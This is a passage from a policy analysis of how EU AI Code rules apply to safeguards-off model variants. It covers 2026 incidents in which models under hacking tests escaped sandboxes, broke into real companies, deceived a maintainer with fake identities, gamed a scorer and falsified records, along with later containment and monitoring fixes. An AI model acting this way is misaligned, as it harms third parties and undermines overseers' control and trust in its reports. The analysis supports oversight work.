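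OpenAI has published less detail beyond the promises in its governance framework. According to ai.rud.is, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol with its hacking classifiers disabled in July 2026. So OpenAI provides some evaluators with safeguards-off configurations as well as its "bio-railfree" checkpoints, though how many people have such access is not public.

Anthropic said it disclosed its failures partly so that other developers would look for the same gaps. By mid-August, no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards, according to The Next Web. The lack of such reports is only weak evidence that rivals' access controls are better, because a gap that also disables the warnings meant to reveal it can go unnoticed for months.

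### Tight access and independent testing

The main argument for wider access is that outsiders find problems that developers miss. In thezvi's reading of the August report, UK AISI seems to be much better than Anthropic's other sources at finding new jailbreaks. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, for which Anthropic shared non-public material, found that the section in the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. These cases suggest that evaluators with privileged access can correct a developer's judgement of its own risks, though they don't show that METR needed a helpful-only model.

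More outside access also creates more accounts and possibly more copies. Outside evaluators can make mistakes, and UK AISI's tests in July led to unwanted actions against real systems. A developer may reasonably want to give fewer evaluators access to the helpful-only version than to its product.

The conflict is smaller than it looks, though, when access is through an API. Ten outside groups with five testers each would add 50 people, a thousandth of the number in Anthropic's contractor gap. Under the invented assumption of a one-in-a-million yearly risk per person, they would add about 0.005 percentage points to the yearly chance of serious misuse. A developer that refuses these groups access while leaving large contractor platforms unchecked has its priorities wrong. Each tester may pose a higher risk than this assumes, because skilled testers know which questions to ask, but they are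 also much easier to vet individually.

Some testing doesn't need a stripped variant. Anthropic pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a method that gets past its classifiers on a whole range of dangerous questions. More than 100 people a month have taken part on average. They sign a confidentiality agreement, use dedicated accounts that Anthropic can monitor, and may try only eight set questions. The classifiers have to stay on because the hackers are testing them. Measuring what the model could do without the classifiers requires different access.

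Transferring weights creates a more serious conflict, because each transfer adds a place where someone could steal them. Evaluators usually want the weights so they can fine-tune the model freely. A developer can meet much of that need by letting them submit training data and run the resulting variant on the developer's servers, where both it and the parent model stay. The developer would have to switch off the filters that normally reject harmful training data, and evaluators would have to trust that the service trains the model as requested. A researcher who wants to test a new training method may still need to work on the developer's premises.

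Developers could also use security as an excuse to keep critics out. Measure 3.5 offers evaluators some protection after release. Samwald and colleagues forbid retaliation against evaluators who follow certain rules, and developers' disclosure procedures can delay publication by at most 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. Evaluators lose this protection if they intentionally use their access for activities that pose "a significant risk to public safety and ...". With a stripped variant, the developer and evaluator could disagree about which activities pose such a risk, because an evaluator might have the model write a working exploit to show that it can. They should agree in writing beforehand which dangerous outputs the test may produce and who may keep them.

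## What did the 2026 incidents show about containing models under test?

Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests in 2026, and a model under test at a British government institute tried to deceive real people. None of the developers reported stolen weights. A running model can therefore act outside its test even if its weights are protected. Preventing this requires containment, which the EU's Code addresses mostly through general duties.

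### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested two of its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. The other, a research prototype OpenAI never intended to release, was responsible for most of what followed. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that both models had "reduced cyber refusals" and ran without the production classifiers, because it wanted to measure the most they could do. It is unclear from that wording whether OpenAI had altered the models' weights or only switched off outside protections.

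The test environment had no direct internet access, but the agents got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in software the environment relied on. They inferred that Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, might hold the answers to the test. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used a few accounts belonging to customers of other online services.

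Hugging Face noticed the attack first, contained it, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face first tried to use a leading American model for its defence, but switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai because the American model's safeguards got in the way. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alarm alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own network. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies matched their evidence.

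OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided the test could continue, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* also recounts. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, four days before the agents entered Hugging Face's servers.

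### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. It disclosed them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three happened in tests built by Irregular, an Israeli company that evaluates models for several developers. The earliest dated from April.

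Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models in its prompt that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left them with it. Anthropic had switched off its classifiers and the usual monitoring for the same reason as OpenAI, but the models kept their safety training. Anthropic states that they were not helpful-only versions, so these were safeguards-off configurations.

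In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January 2026, which the first search had missed. Staff came across it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

| Model | Who was affected | What the model did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A company that shared its name with the fictional target; the model took credentials and user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
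| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that installed its malicious software package, one of them a security company's | Reasoned that it was still in a simulation |
| Internal research model | A company with an online application | Stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Third parties | Broke in after trying and failing to abort its task |

Two of the first three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third at the end of July. In a letter of 2 September, US congressman Greg Casar (2026) pointed out that the earliest of those incidents had gone undetected for about three months. He saw nothing in Anthropic's answers to suggest that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The January case, which Anthropic disclosed a week after the letter, had gone unnoticed for even longer.

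### The UK AI Security Institute's test

UK AISI ran the third set of tests itself, on simulated networks. It had switched off the developers' hacking classifiers for the same reason the companies had. It had also given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, which meant they didn't have to escape from anything to get online.

UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it admits that harm was only narrowly avoided in several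 cases.

The institute's general security monitoring caught the activity on 28 July, when it flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff stopped every run within an hour. Monitoring designed to follow the test itself might have stopped the agents days earlier, but the institute had none.

### Were safeguards off at Meta and Google?

Neither Meta's nor OpenAI's public account establishes what the incidents showed about containing models under test. On 5 August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company during a test. In a statement to CNN quoted by Willison (2026), it blamed a configuration error at Irregular that left internet access open. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) also attributes the incident to a configuration error, unlike the OpenAI incident, in which an agent exploited an unknown flaw. A spokesperson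 told Fortune (2026) that the model had behaved much like other companies' models in earlier cases, and promised a full retrospective.

On 7 August, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) asked Meta whether removing or reducing safeguards had induced the behaviour in the model, which her letter names as Muse Spark 1.1. She also asked who at Meta may approve a test with reduced refusals. Her letter suggests that she suspected reduced safeguards, but it is not evidence that Meta had reduced them.

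Google confirmed on 18 September that a Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, again in tests run by Irregular. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the model stopped each time it identified the company as real, and that Irregular had notified the developers concerned in late July. Google considered the cases neither misalignment nor serious enough to disclose, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. Google did not name the model, and neither article describes its safeguards. Developers commonly switch off classifiers for such tests, so Meta and Google may well have done so, but this is an inference.

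### Weight security and containment under the Code

The EU AI Act may not have covered OpenAI's unreleased prototype, but it probably covered GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI was already selling that model in the EU. The discussion below assumes that the Act and the Code apply.

The three risks named in Commitment 6 (unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft) all concern what someone does to the model. The commitment does not cover an agent breaking into a stranger's server, because the unauthorised access is to the server rather than the model. The incidents also did not involve exfiltration as defined in the Code, which requires weights to leave secure storage. Anthropic states that Claude never exfiltrated itself in the three cases it disclosed in July, and OpenAI's report describes no copying of weights.

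Appendix 4.4(3) comes closer because it calls for sandboxes, the isolated environments in which developers run models. But it belongs to the rules on insider threats, where the main concern is a model that copies out its own weights or sabotages its developer, rather than one that attacks outsiders. In UK AISI's test, virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems, and none tried to break through. A sandbox can therefore protect the weights and the tester's own network while the model inside it attacks other people over a permitted connection.

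The general duty to keep systemic risk acceptable throughout a model's lifecycle fits best. The Code requires signatories to assess loss of control and cyber offence, among other risks, and a hacking test without safeguards can involve both. Under Measure 4.2, a developer that cannot show its test environment will contain the model must therefore strengthen the containment or choose a less dangerous test before continuing.

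A developer could reasonably argue that the Anthropic cases, taken one at a time, don't amount to systemic risk, since that term means large-scale harm and a few hundred rows of stolen data are far below that level. The argument is weaker for OpenAI, whose agents went from a single foothold to administrator access across several of Hugging Face's computing clusters in under 13 hours. The developer also has to judge the risk before the run, when it doesn't know which company the model might reach.

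Poor containment can also put model weights at risk. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to part of the company's own cloud infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios. Commitment 6 covers this kind of intrusion, even when the intruder is an AI model. There are no reports that the agents reached any weights, but someone trying to steal weights would want the same kind of access.

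These attacks came from models that the testers were running themselves, so securing the weights alone does not protect against a model that acts outside its test.

### The Code's reporting deadlines

Commitment 9 covers serious incidents. Measure 9.1 is about how a developer learns of them, with an emphasis on outside sources such as media reports, incident databases and messages from users. Measure 9.2 lists what the developer must record and report, including the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and, later, the root cause.

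Measure 9.3 sets the deadlines for a first report to the AI Office. They run from the day the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement:

- two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes exfiltration of weights and cyberattacks
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for certain breaches of fundamental rights

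While an incident remains unresolved, the developer must update its report at least every four weeks, and it must send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Unlike the security rules, these deadlines do cover a model that attacks outsiders while its weights stay in place. (The US state laws described earlier use narrower definitions.)

| Event | When the developer knew | Five-day deadline | Would it have met the deadline? |
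|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: takeover of its own internal service | 5 July | 10 July | No known report, but the duty is doubtful |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 20 July | 25 July | Probably |
| Anthropic: first three cases | 24 July | 29 July | Probably, but the exact date matters |
| Anthropic: January case | August, exact day not public | Five days after discovery | Unknown |
| Google: three companies | Late July, from Irregular | About the start of August | Unknown |
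| UK AISI: Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol | When UK AISI told the developers | Five days after that | Unknown, and the duty is doubtful |

The two "probably" entries rely on the officials cited earlier, who said OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission before the incidents became public. OpenAI published its disclosure on 21 July, well within its five days. Anthropic published on 30 July, one day after its deadline, so it was on time only if it had told the Commission by the 29th. Even a timely warning may not satisfy Measure 9.2 if it was informal.

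The Hugging Face intrusion was clearly a serious breach. Opus 4.7's theft of credentials and production data probably was too. UK AISI's case is more doubtful because the most serious attempts failed and the Code's reporting duty depends on what the model's involvement led to. Google has signed the Code, so it may still have had to tell the AI Office about the break-ins, even though it decided they did not warrant public disclosure. Meta has not signed, so the Code's five-day deadline doesn't bind it, but Article 55 of the Act requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay.

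The takeover of OpenAI's internal service is the hardest case. If a breach of the developer's own systems counts, a report was due on 10 July, the day before the agents entered Hugging Face's production servers. OpenAI could argue that the service was a research tool and that it had contained the problem. Reporting the takeover might not have prevented the later attack, but it would have required someone to write down the chain of events, including the message board, whose significance OpenAI's incident leaders had not understood.

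The deadlines start only when the developer becomes aware of an incident, so Anthropic could overlook one for months and still report it on time.

### New conditions for testers

After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside organisations' hacking tests of its unreleased models. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which it published on 31 August, sets out conditions for every organisation that tests such models with reduced hacking safeguards. Outside testing has resumed under these conditions, which Anthropic has also adopted for its own tests.

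By default, the test runs in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model's own interface. The access keys for that interface stay outside the sandbox. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester must first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its scope.

Before a run, the tester confirms that the sandbox is sealed. The tester also has the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by examining its configuration and then by trying to escape. This trial takes place under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. The tester must also confirm that the task has a solution, since agents often look for other methods when the intended one is unavailable.

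Every prompt must state which targets, actions and networks are in scope. Anthropic wants these limits phrased as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment. Its earlier prompts had made a false claim of this kind.

*Live monitoring* follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run. If the model leaves the permitted scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise.

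Live monitoring is needed even after careful checks, because failures can be rare. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If every run carried that risk independently, a thousand trial runs would have only about a 4% chance of revealing the problem. (The real risk was much higher in the few tests where the model could easily reach a plausible real target.)

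The conditions apply only to partners who run hacking tests with their own tools. Anthropic was still preparing similar rules for all partners with access to Mythos 5. Anthropic also found that one type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. The live monitors caught these behaviours reliably in tests.

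OpenAI instead changed its own infrastructure, and now bars high-risk workloads from the internet, including indirect routes through shared services. These workloads must run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, so that a single flaw is not enough for a model to get out. OpenAI is also extending automated monitoring of models' reasoning to training and testing. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, who are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the decision on 27 June to let the test continue would have needed a much better justification. OpenAI shut down the prototype and restricted access to its weights.

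UK AISI will now require a specific justification for internet access and is adding live monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable. These changes address its own failure, which more sandboxing against escape would not have prevented.

### Missing safeguards, misalignment or poor containment?

The missing safeguards may be to blame, because the ordinary ones would probably have stopped the incidents. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. OpenAI's tests of its production protections gave similar results. Casar objected that nobody outside Anthropic could check such claims while the company withheld its logs. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript a week later and has given METR broad access for an independent review.

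Leaving the classifiers on would have prevented the harm, but it would also have prevented the tests, because the classifiers block the hacking that the tests measure. Other protections are easier to keep. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production system prompt and agent software could cut the models' tendency to attack out-of-scope systems more than a hundredfold, compared with the lighter prompts it uses in research. A tester could keep such instructions while switching off the classifiers, although the instructions might also lower the measured score somewhat.

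Missing classifiers also cannot explain why models behaved so differently under the same conditions. In UK AISI's test, Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6-Sol did so in one of 35, or 3%, and the other five models in none of their 44. Some agents reused material that earlier ones had left behind, so the runs were not fully independent, but the difference is large. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the attack on the software project from a particular point, Mythos 5 launched it 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

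In July, Anthropic described its cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with clearer signs that the targets were real. The model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. The internal model that stopped probably did so by chance, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

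This also weakens Google's argument that, because Gemini stopped, its cases were not misalignment. Stopping once is limited evidence of how a model would behave in a hundred reruns, and in each case Gemini stopped only after it had broken in.

Training seems to have contributed to the incidents. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes earned rewards for getting around the limits of their environment, and that this became more common during one of the prototype's training runs. Impossible tasks made matters worse during the tests themselves. No model has solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The agents also tried to deceive the scoring system. METR and the research organisation Redwood Research found that the agents developed a universal cheat within four hours and then spent days trying to get the scorer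 to accept it (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

Even so, containment is the better basis for a legal duty. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. A tester can check a network connection before a run, but nobody can yet check a model's alignment as reliably. Anthropic's pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment this severe. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, its newer models still took seriously harmful actions about 30% of the time, down from about 80% for Mythos 5.

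Containment failed in different ways, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns that treating the OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI cases as one problem will lead to the wrong remedy. In Irregular's tests, someone needed to check that the connection was closed. OpenAI's environment was closed but not strong enough to contain the models, and staff did not act on the alarms. UK AISI needed limits on what its agents could do with a connection they were allowed to use.

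The incidents give only indirect evidence about variants with the most safeguards removed. Anthropic's models still had their safety training, and no developer has identified a helpful-only or uplift-tuned variant among the models involved. A variant with less safety training might be more willing to attack a real company, or it might follow an instruction to stay in scope. Until someone has tested this in a sealed environment, testers have no good reason to give such a variant weaker containment than these models needed.

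## Must a variant be kept or deleted when testing ends?

Neither the EU AI Act nor its Code requires a developer to delete or keep a stripped variant after testing, but a developer that keeps one must continue to protect it. Commitment 6 of the Code (Samwald et al.) ends this duty only when the public can download the model's parameters or the developer has "securely deleted" them. The Code sets no deadline for deletion and does not define "securely deleted". The duty could therefore last for decades, unless an open model becomes more capable than the variant and the exemption for weaker models applies.

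A developer must still delete the variant if it cannot reduce the risk of theft to an acceptable level. Commitment 6 requires that risk to be acceptable, and a file can be stolen even if nobody uses it.

### Records and weights

The Code is more specific about records. Measure 10.1 requires a developer to keep detailed descriptions of its evaluations, including the results and strategies, for at least ten years after it places the model on the market. Measure 9.4 requires the developer to keep its information about a serious incident for at least five years from the date of the incident or of the documentation, whichever is later. Neither measure mentions weights, so a developer can delete a variant the day after a test and still comply with both. If the parent model never reaches the market, the ten-year period never starts, and the Code doesn't specify how long the developer must keep the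 evaluation records.

A developer should save complete evaluation transcripts before deleting a variant, because it can't generate new samples from the variant afterward. Its Model Report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office may later ask for many more.

Those transcripts can be dangerous too, because a helpful-only variant's answers in a biology test may include usable instructions for growing a pathogen. The protections in Appendix 4.2 cover only weights, so they don't apply to answers left on a shared drive after the developer deletes the variant.

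Before deleting the weights, the developer should record a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short number that changes if even one weight changes. If a suspicious file later appears online, the developer can compare fingerprints to check whether it is an exact copy of the deleted variant. This check would not identify an altered copy.

### Reasons to keep the weights

One reason to keep a variant is to let others check a result. The Code requires evaluations to be reproducible, but it accepts several kinds of proof, such as giving the AI Office the test data, code and elicitation methods. None of these strictly requires the developer to keep the weights. But if a second laboratory doubts a score, the most direct check is to rerun the same variant with the same prompts and tools. A rebuilt variant would have slightly different weights, so a different score might come from the rebuilding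 rather than an error in the first test.

Outside evaluators may also need the variant after the parent's release. Measure 3.5 entitles them to the helpful-only version, but only "if it exists", which gives developers an incentive to delete it. A developer that does so on launch day can offer evaluators the next least restricted version, which may refuse some of their questions. The Code does not forbid this, although deleting a version to avoid scrutiny would be hard to reconcile with the Code's purpose. A sensible minimum is to keep the helpful-only version until the monitoring period ends, when the developer withdraws the model from the market.

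Old variants are also useful for comparison with new models, for example when a developer wants to show that a new model is no more capable than an earlier one and so needs less testing. Suppose a better biology benchmark appears after the earlier model's release. The earlier model's ordinary version scores 45% because it refuses many questions, its helpful-only version scores 66%, and the new model's helpful-only version scores 60%. The new model looks more capable than the earlier one if the developer compares it with the ordinary version, but not if the developer compares the two helpful-only versions. The developer can make the second comparison, which is the fair one, only if it still has the old variant.

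The same need arises when testing methods improve. Measure 7.6 requires a developer to update its Model Report if new developments materially undermine its case that the risks are acceptable, and it gives better evaluation methods as an example. A year after a model's release, someone may find a way to elicit much stronger capabilities from it, and the developer would then want to repeat the original tests.

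The strongest reason to keep a variant is that it may be needed as evidence after an incident. Anthropic withdrew its first explanation of the Mythos 5 intrusion after rerunning the model from points in the transcript, which it could not have done without the weights. Its January 2026 case, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, was discovered only in August. If Anthropic had deleted every test version after 90 days, that version would have been gone months before the discovery.

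### What secure deletion must reach

Deleting a file usually removes only its entry in the computer's index. The data stay on the disk, where recovery software can often read them, until something else overwrites them. Even overwriting the file may not erase the old data, because solid-state drives may write the new data to a different place.

The larger difficulty is finding every copy. The last few checkpoints from a fine-tuning run may be almost as capable as the finished variant. Backup systems copy whole disks automatically. Engineers convert weights into smaller or faster formats for particular machines, and the servers that run the variant may keep their own copies. An adapter may survive both as a separate file and inside a merged model. Suppose, with invented figures, that a variant exists in 20 places and the developer has a 2% chance of overlooking each one. The chance that at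 least one copy survives is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

The Code's register of copies should lower that figure, but only if staff have recorded every copy they made.

Destroying the encryption keys avoids much of the search for copies. If the developer encrypted every copy with a key that it used for nothing else, it can erase the key and leave the unreadable files where they are. A computer that tried a billion billion keys every second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try every possible 256-bit key. Erasing the key also works for encrypted backups that the developer has forgotten, and for stolen encrypted copies if the thief never got the key.

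Deleting a variant by destroying its encryption key works only if the developer prepared for it. If the variant shares a key with its parent, destroying that key destroys the parent too, so a developer that plans to delete a variant should give it a separate key before training starts. The developer must also know which keys could still unlock the file, because keys have backups and companies often encrypt one key with another. Destroying a key doesn't affect a copy that someone saved unencrypted during a rushed experiment.

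Copies held by evaluators are harder to control. If the evaluator used the developer's hardware, the developer can destroy the key on that machine. If the developer handed over the weights, it has to rely on the evaluator's word or an inspection, and neither can prove that no other copy exists. Evaluators are also targets for attackers. In early May 2026, hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models ran a campaign against METR, probing its public systems and trying to phish its staff (METR, 2026).

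### Why deletion may gain little

Deleting a helpful-only variant stored alongside its parent model hardly changes what a thief can do, because the thief could steal the parent and remove its safeguards at little expense. Deletion also ends misuse by people with access to the variant, which is the larger danger it poses, but the developer could end that misuse just as well by no longer letting anyone run it.

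For an uplift-tuned variant, the result depends on what else remains. Suppose the variant would do 1,300 units of harm in a thief's hands and the parent 1,000, as before, and that the thief could do 1,250 with the parent, the specialist training data and the recipe. The yearly chance of theft is again 2%. If everything sits in one store, the amounts added to the parent's own risk are:

- with the variant, data and recipe: 2% × 300 = 6 units a year
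- after deleting only the variant: 2% × 250 = 5 units
- after deleting the data and recipe too: 0 units

Deleting the variant alone removes a sixth of the added risk. To get the full benefit, a developer must also delete the tuning data and recipe, or guard them as strictly as model weights. Appendix 4.2 requires neither, but the Code's definition of exfiltration includes taking a model's "associated assets". A developer might therefore have to report the theft of tuning data even though the Code lists no specific protection for it.

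OpenAI's tuned versions of gpt-oss are an extreme case because the original model is public. OpenAI kept the tuned versions private, but it could have done that by either storing or deleting them. Deleting them would keep a thief from getting only what the specialist training added, which was modest.

### OpenAI's quarantined research model

In July 2026 OpenAI kept the research prototype that had led the attack on Hugging Face, but restricted access to it. The prototype was not clearly a stripped variant with altered weights, but OpenAI never meant to release it, so the choice between keeping and deleting it was much the same.

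By 23 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, staff had shut down the known workloads that used the prototype's family of models and locked down the weights. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype and models derived from it. On 28 July it announced that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the prototype from research access. The next day it shut down another, little-used checkpoint from the same family. OpenAI had missed this checkpoint in a company-wide response to a serious incident, so a routine clean-up after an ordinary test could easily miss one too.

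OpenAI then moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys. It did not say why it was replacing the keys, but the agents had accessed stored secrets on 19 July, which would be a good reason not to trust the old ones. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes these steps as "quarantining" the weights. OpenAI did not mention deleting them in its July and August accounts.

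Quarantine was probably the right decision. OpenAI did not yet understand why the model had acted as it did, and regulators were starting to ask questions. US courts can penalise a company that destroys evidence it should have kept for a foreseeable lawsuit. Deleting the weights would also have left investigators with only incomplete records. In the independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, Greenblatt and two METR researchers found that most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. In at least 96 of them, agents had falsified some of the recorded output. The falsifications they found were small and obvious tests, but they show that a model under test may tamper with the records that would remain if it were deleted.

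The quarantine also limited the investigation. The investigators could not query the prototype, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either, so they had to work from transcripts and the agents' messages. Whether the agents would have done something worse under different circumstances was outside the agreed scope, and answering that question would have required running the model. A quarantined model is useful as evidence only if someone can reopen access under controlled conditions. The process described in OpenAI's technical report would allow this, because it returns models to use one workload at a time, with network restrictions and monitoring.

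The same investigation provides an example of a stripped variant worth keeping. The investigators were using GPT-5.6 Sol for their analysis, but OpenAI's hacking classifiers at first interfered. OpenAI switched the classifiers off for them and also supplied a "rail-free" version of the model, which they used for part of the work.

If Commitment 6 covers the prototype, OpenAI would have to keep up the register, encryption and access controls for as long as it has the weights, even while the prototype is quarantined.

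### Does Anthropic's promise to preserve models cover variants?

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping all its publicly released models, and those it deploys for "significant internal use", for at least as long as the company exists. Stripped variants are not publicly released, but some might count as models in significant internal use, a term Anthropic does not define. A helpful-only model that writes training examples for classifiers for months could qualify, but a refusal-removed copy made for a single test almost certainly would not.

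Anthropic's reasons for the promise mostly concern models that people use. It cites users' attachment to particular models, the possibility that models have welfare, and tests in which Claude models misbehaved to avoid being replaced. A fourth reason, its wish to study past models, is the only one that clearly applies to a variant made for testing. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* also concerns a released model, which the company retired in January 2026.

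The promise still affects variants indirectly. If Anthropic keeps a parent model for the life of the company, deleting that model's helpful-only version will never improve security much. The promise also makes no exception for weights that Anthropic finds it cannot protect, although its scaling policy at the time required it to delete such weights if interim measures failed.

In *On model weight preservation*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom objects to the promise for a similar reason. He imagines that Anthropic discovers, some time after releasing a model, that it is extremely good at designing biological weapons. Keeping the weights might then be reckless, because an outsider could steal them or an AI could copy them out. He concludes that Anthropic should not have made the promise. His objection is stronger for an uplift-tuned variant, because its developer trained it to be dangerous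 and no users would miss it. A commenter on the post suggests a compromise in which researchers study the dangerous model in a facility with no network connection and delete it on a fixed date.

### Four policies compared

The table below applies the earlier invented figures to four policies. It assumes a 0.1% chance each year that someone steals the variant from a separate offline store. That thief would not otherwise have had the parent model, so the variant's full harm counts. For the uplift-tuned variant, the expected harm is 0.1% × 1,300 = 1.3 units a year.

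| Policy | Added risk in the first year, helpful-only | Added risk in the first year, uplift-tuned | Evidence that survives | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | 0 | 0 | Records | Rebuilding the variant if anyone needs it again |
| Delete after six months offline | 0.5 | 0.7 | Weights for six months, then records | Six months of protection and a search for copies |
| Keep encrypted offline | 1.0 | 1.3 | Weights and records | Protection with no end date |
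| Keep in use | 2.2 | 9.0 | Weights and records, ready for new tests | Computing, access controls and monitoring |

The zeros assume that the developer found every copy and, for the uplift-tuned variant, deleted the training data too.

The cost of disk space hardly affects whether to keep or delete a variant. Anthropic describes preserving weights as low-cost, whereas the cost of keeping models publicly available rises roughly in proportion to their number. For a stripped variant, the larger expense is probably the staff time spent guarding the stored weights and checking who can access them.

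A helpful-only variant is safer beside its parent than in a separate offline store, provided it stays encrypted and nobody can run it. It adds only 0.2 units a year beside the parent, compared with 1.0 in the separate store, because a thief who broke into the parent's store would gain little from the extra file. The separate store would be safer only if its yearly chance of theft were below about 0.02%. The uplift-tuned variant clearly belongs in the separate store, which cuts the theft term from 6 units to 1.3. If the developer stores that variant as an adapter, away from a closed parent, the theft term falls almost to zero.

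Keeping a variant in use makes sense mainly for a helpful-only version of a model that is still on the market, because outside evaluators and the developer's own testers may need it at short notice. A refusal-removed variant is a good candidate for immediate deletion unless an incident is under investigation, because the developer can easily make another from the parent model and the small differences between the two will seldom matter.

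For an uplift-tuned variant, the best compromise is usually to keep it offline for a fixed period and then delete it, but six months may be too short. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident. A year would have covered that case, but the downside in the example would be 1.3 units instead of 0.7. The developer would also need to suspend deletion whenever an incident or an official inquiry involved the variant.

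One argument for keeping the variant longer is that it becomes less dangerous as open models improve. The first year of storage is therefore probably the riskiest, and deleting the variant after that destroys evidence for a shrinking gain in safety. This argument is more convincing for general hacking ability, where open models are advancing quickly, than for a narrow skill in biology that open models may not acquire for years.

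### A deadline from biosafety law

US law already sets such deadlines for dangerous germs and toxins, which it calls select agents. Under 42 CFR Part 73, a diagnostic laboratory that finds one in a specimen can avoid the full regulations only if it acts within seven calendar days of identifying it, with exceptions for two toxins, according to FindLaw. The Federal Select Agent Program tells laboratories to transfer the specimen or destroy it by a recognised method, and to secure it until then. An unregistered laboratory that keeps one breaks federal law. The comparison with stripped variants fails in several ways. The deadline is for laboratories that come across an agent during other work, whereas an AI developer makes its variant on purpose. That makes the developer more like a registered laboratory, which may keep such agents under strict security. The seven days also start when the agent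 is identified, while a developer may need weeks of testing to learn how dangerous its variant is. Deleting a file is also less certain than sterilising a specimen, because a perfect copy may survive elsewhere. The reporting rule would transfer well, however. Laboratories must file a form that reports what finally happened to the agent, and the Code has no equivalent for deleted variants.
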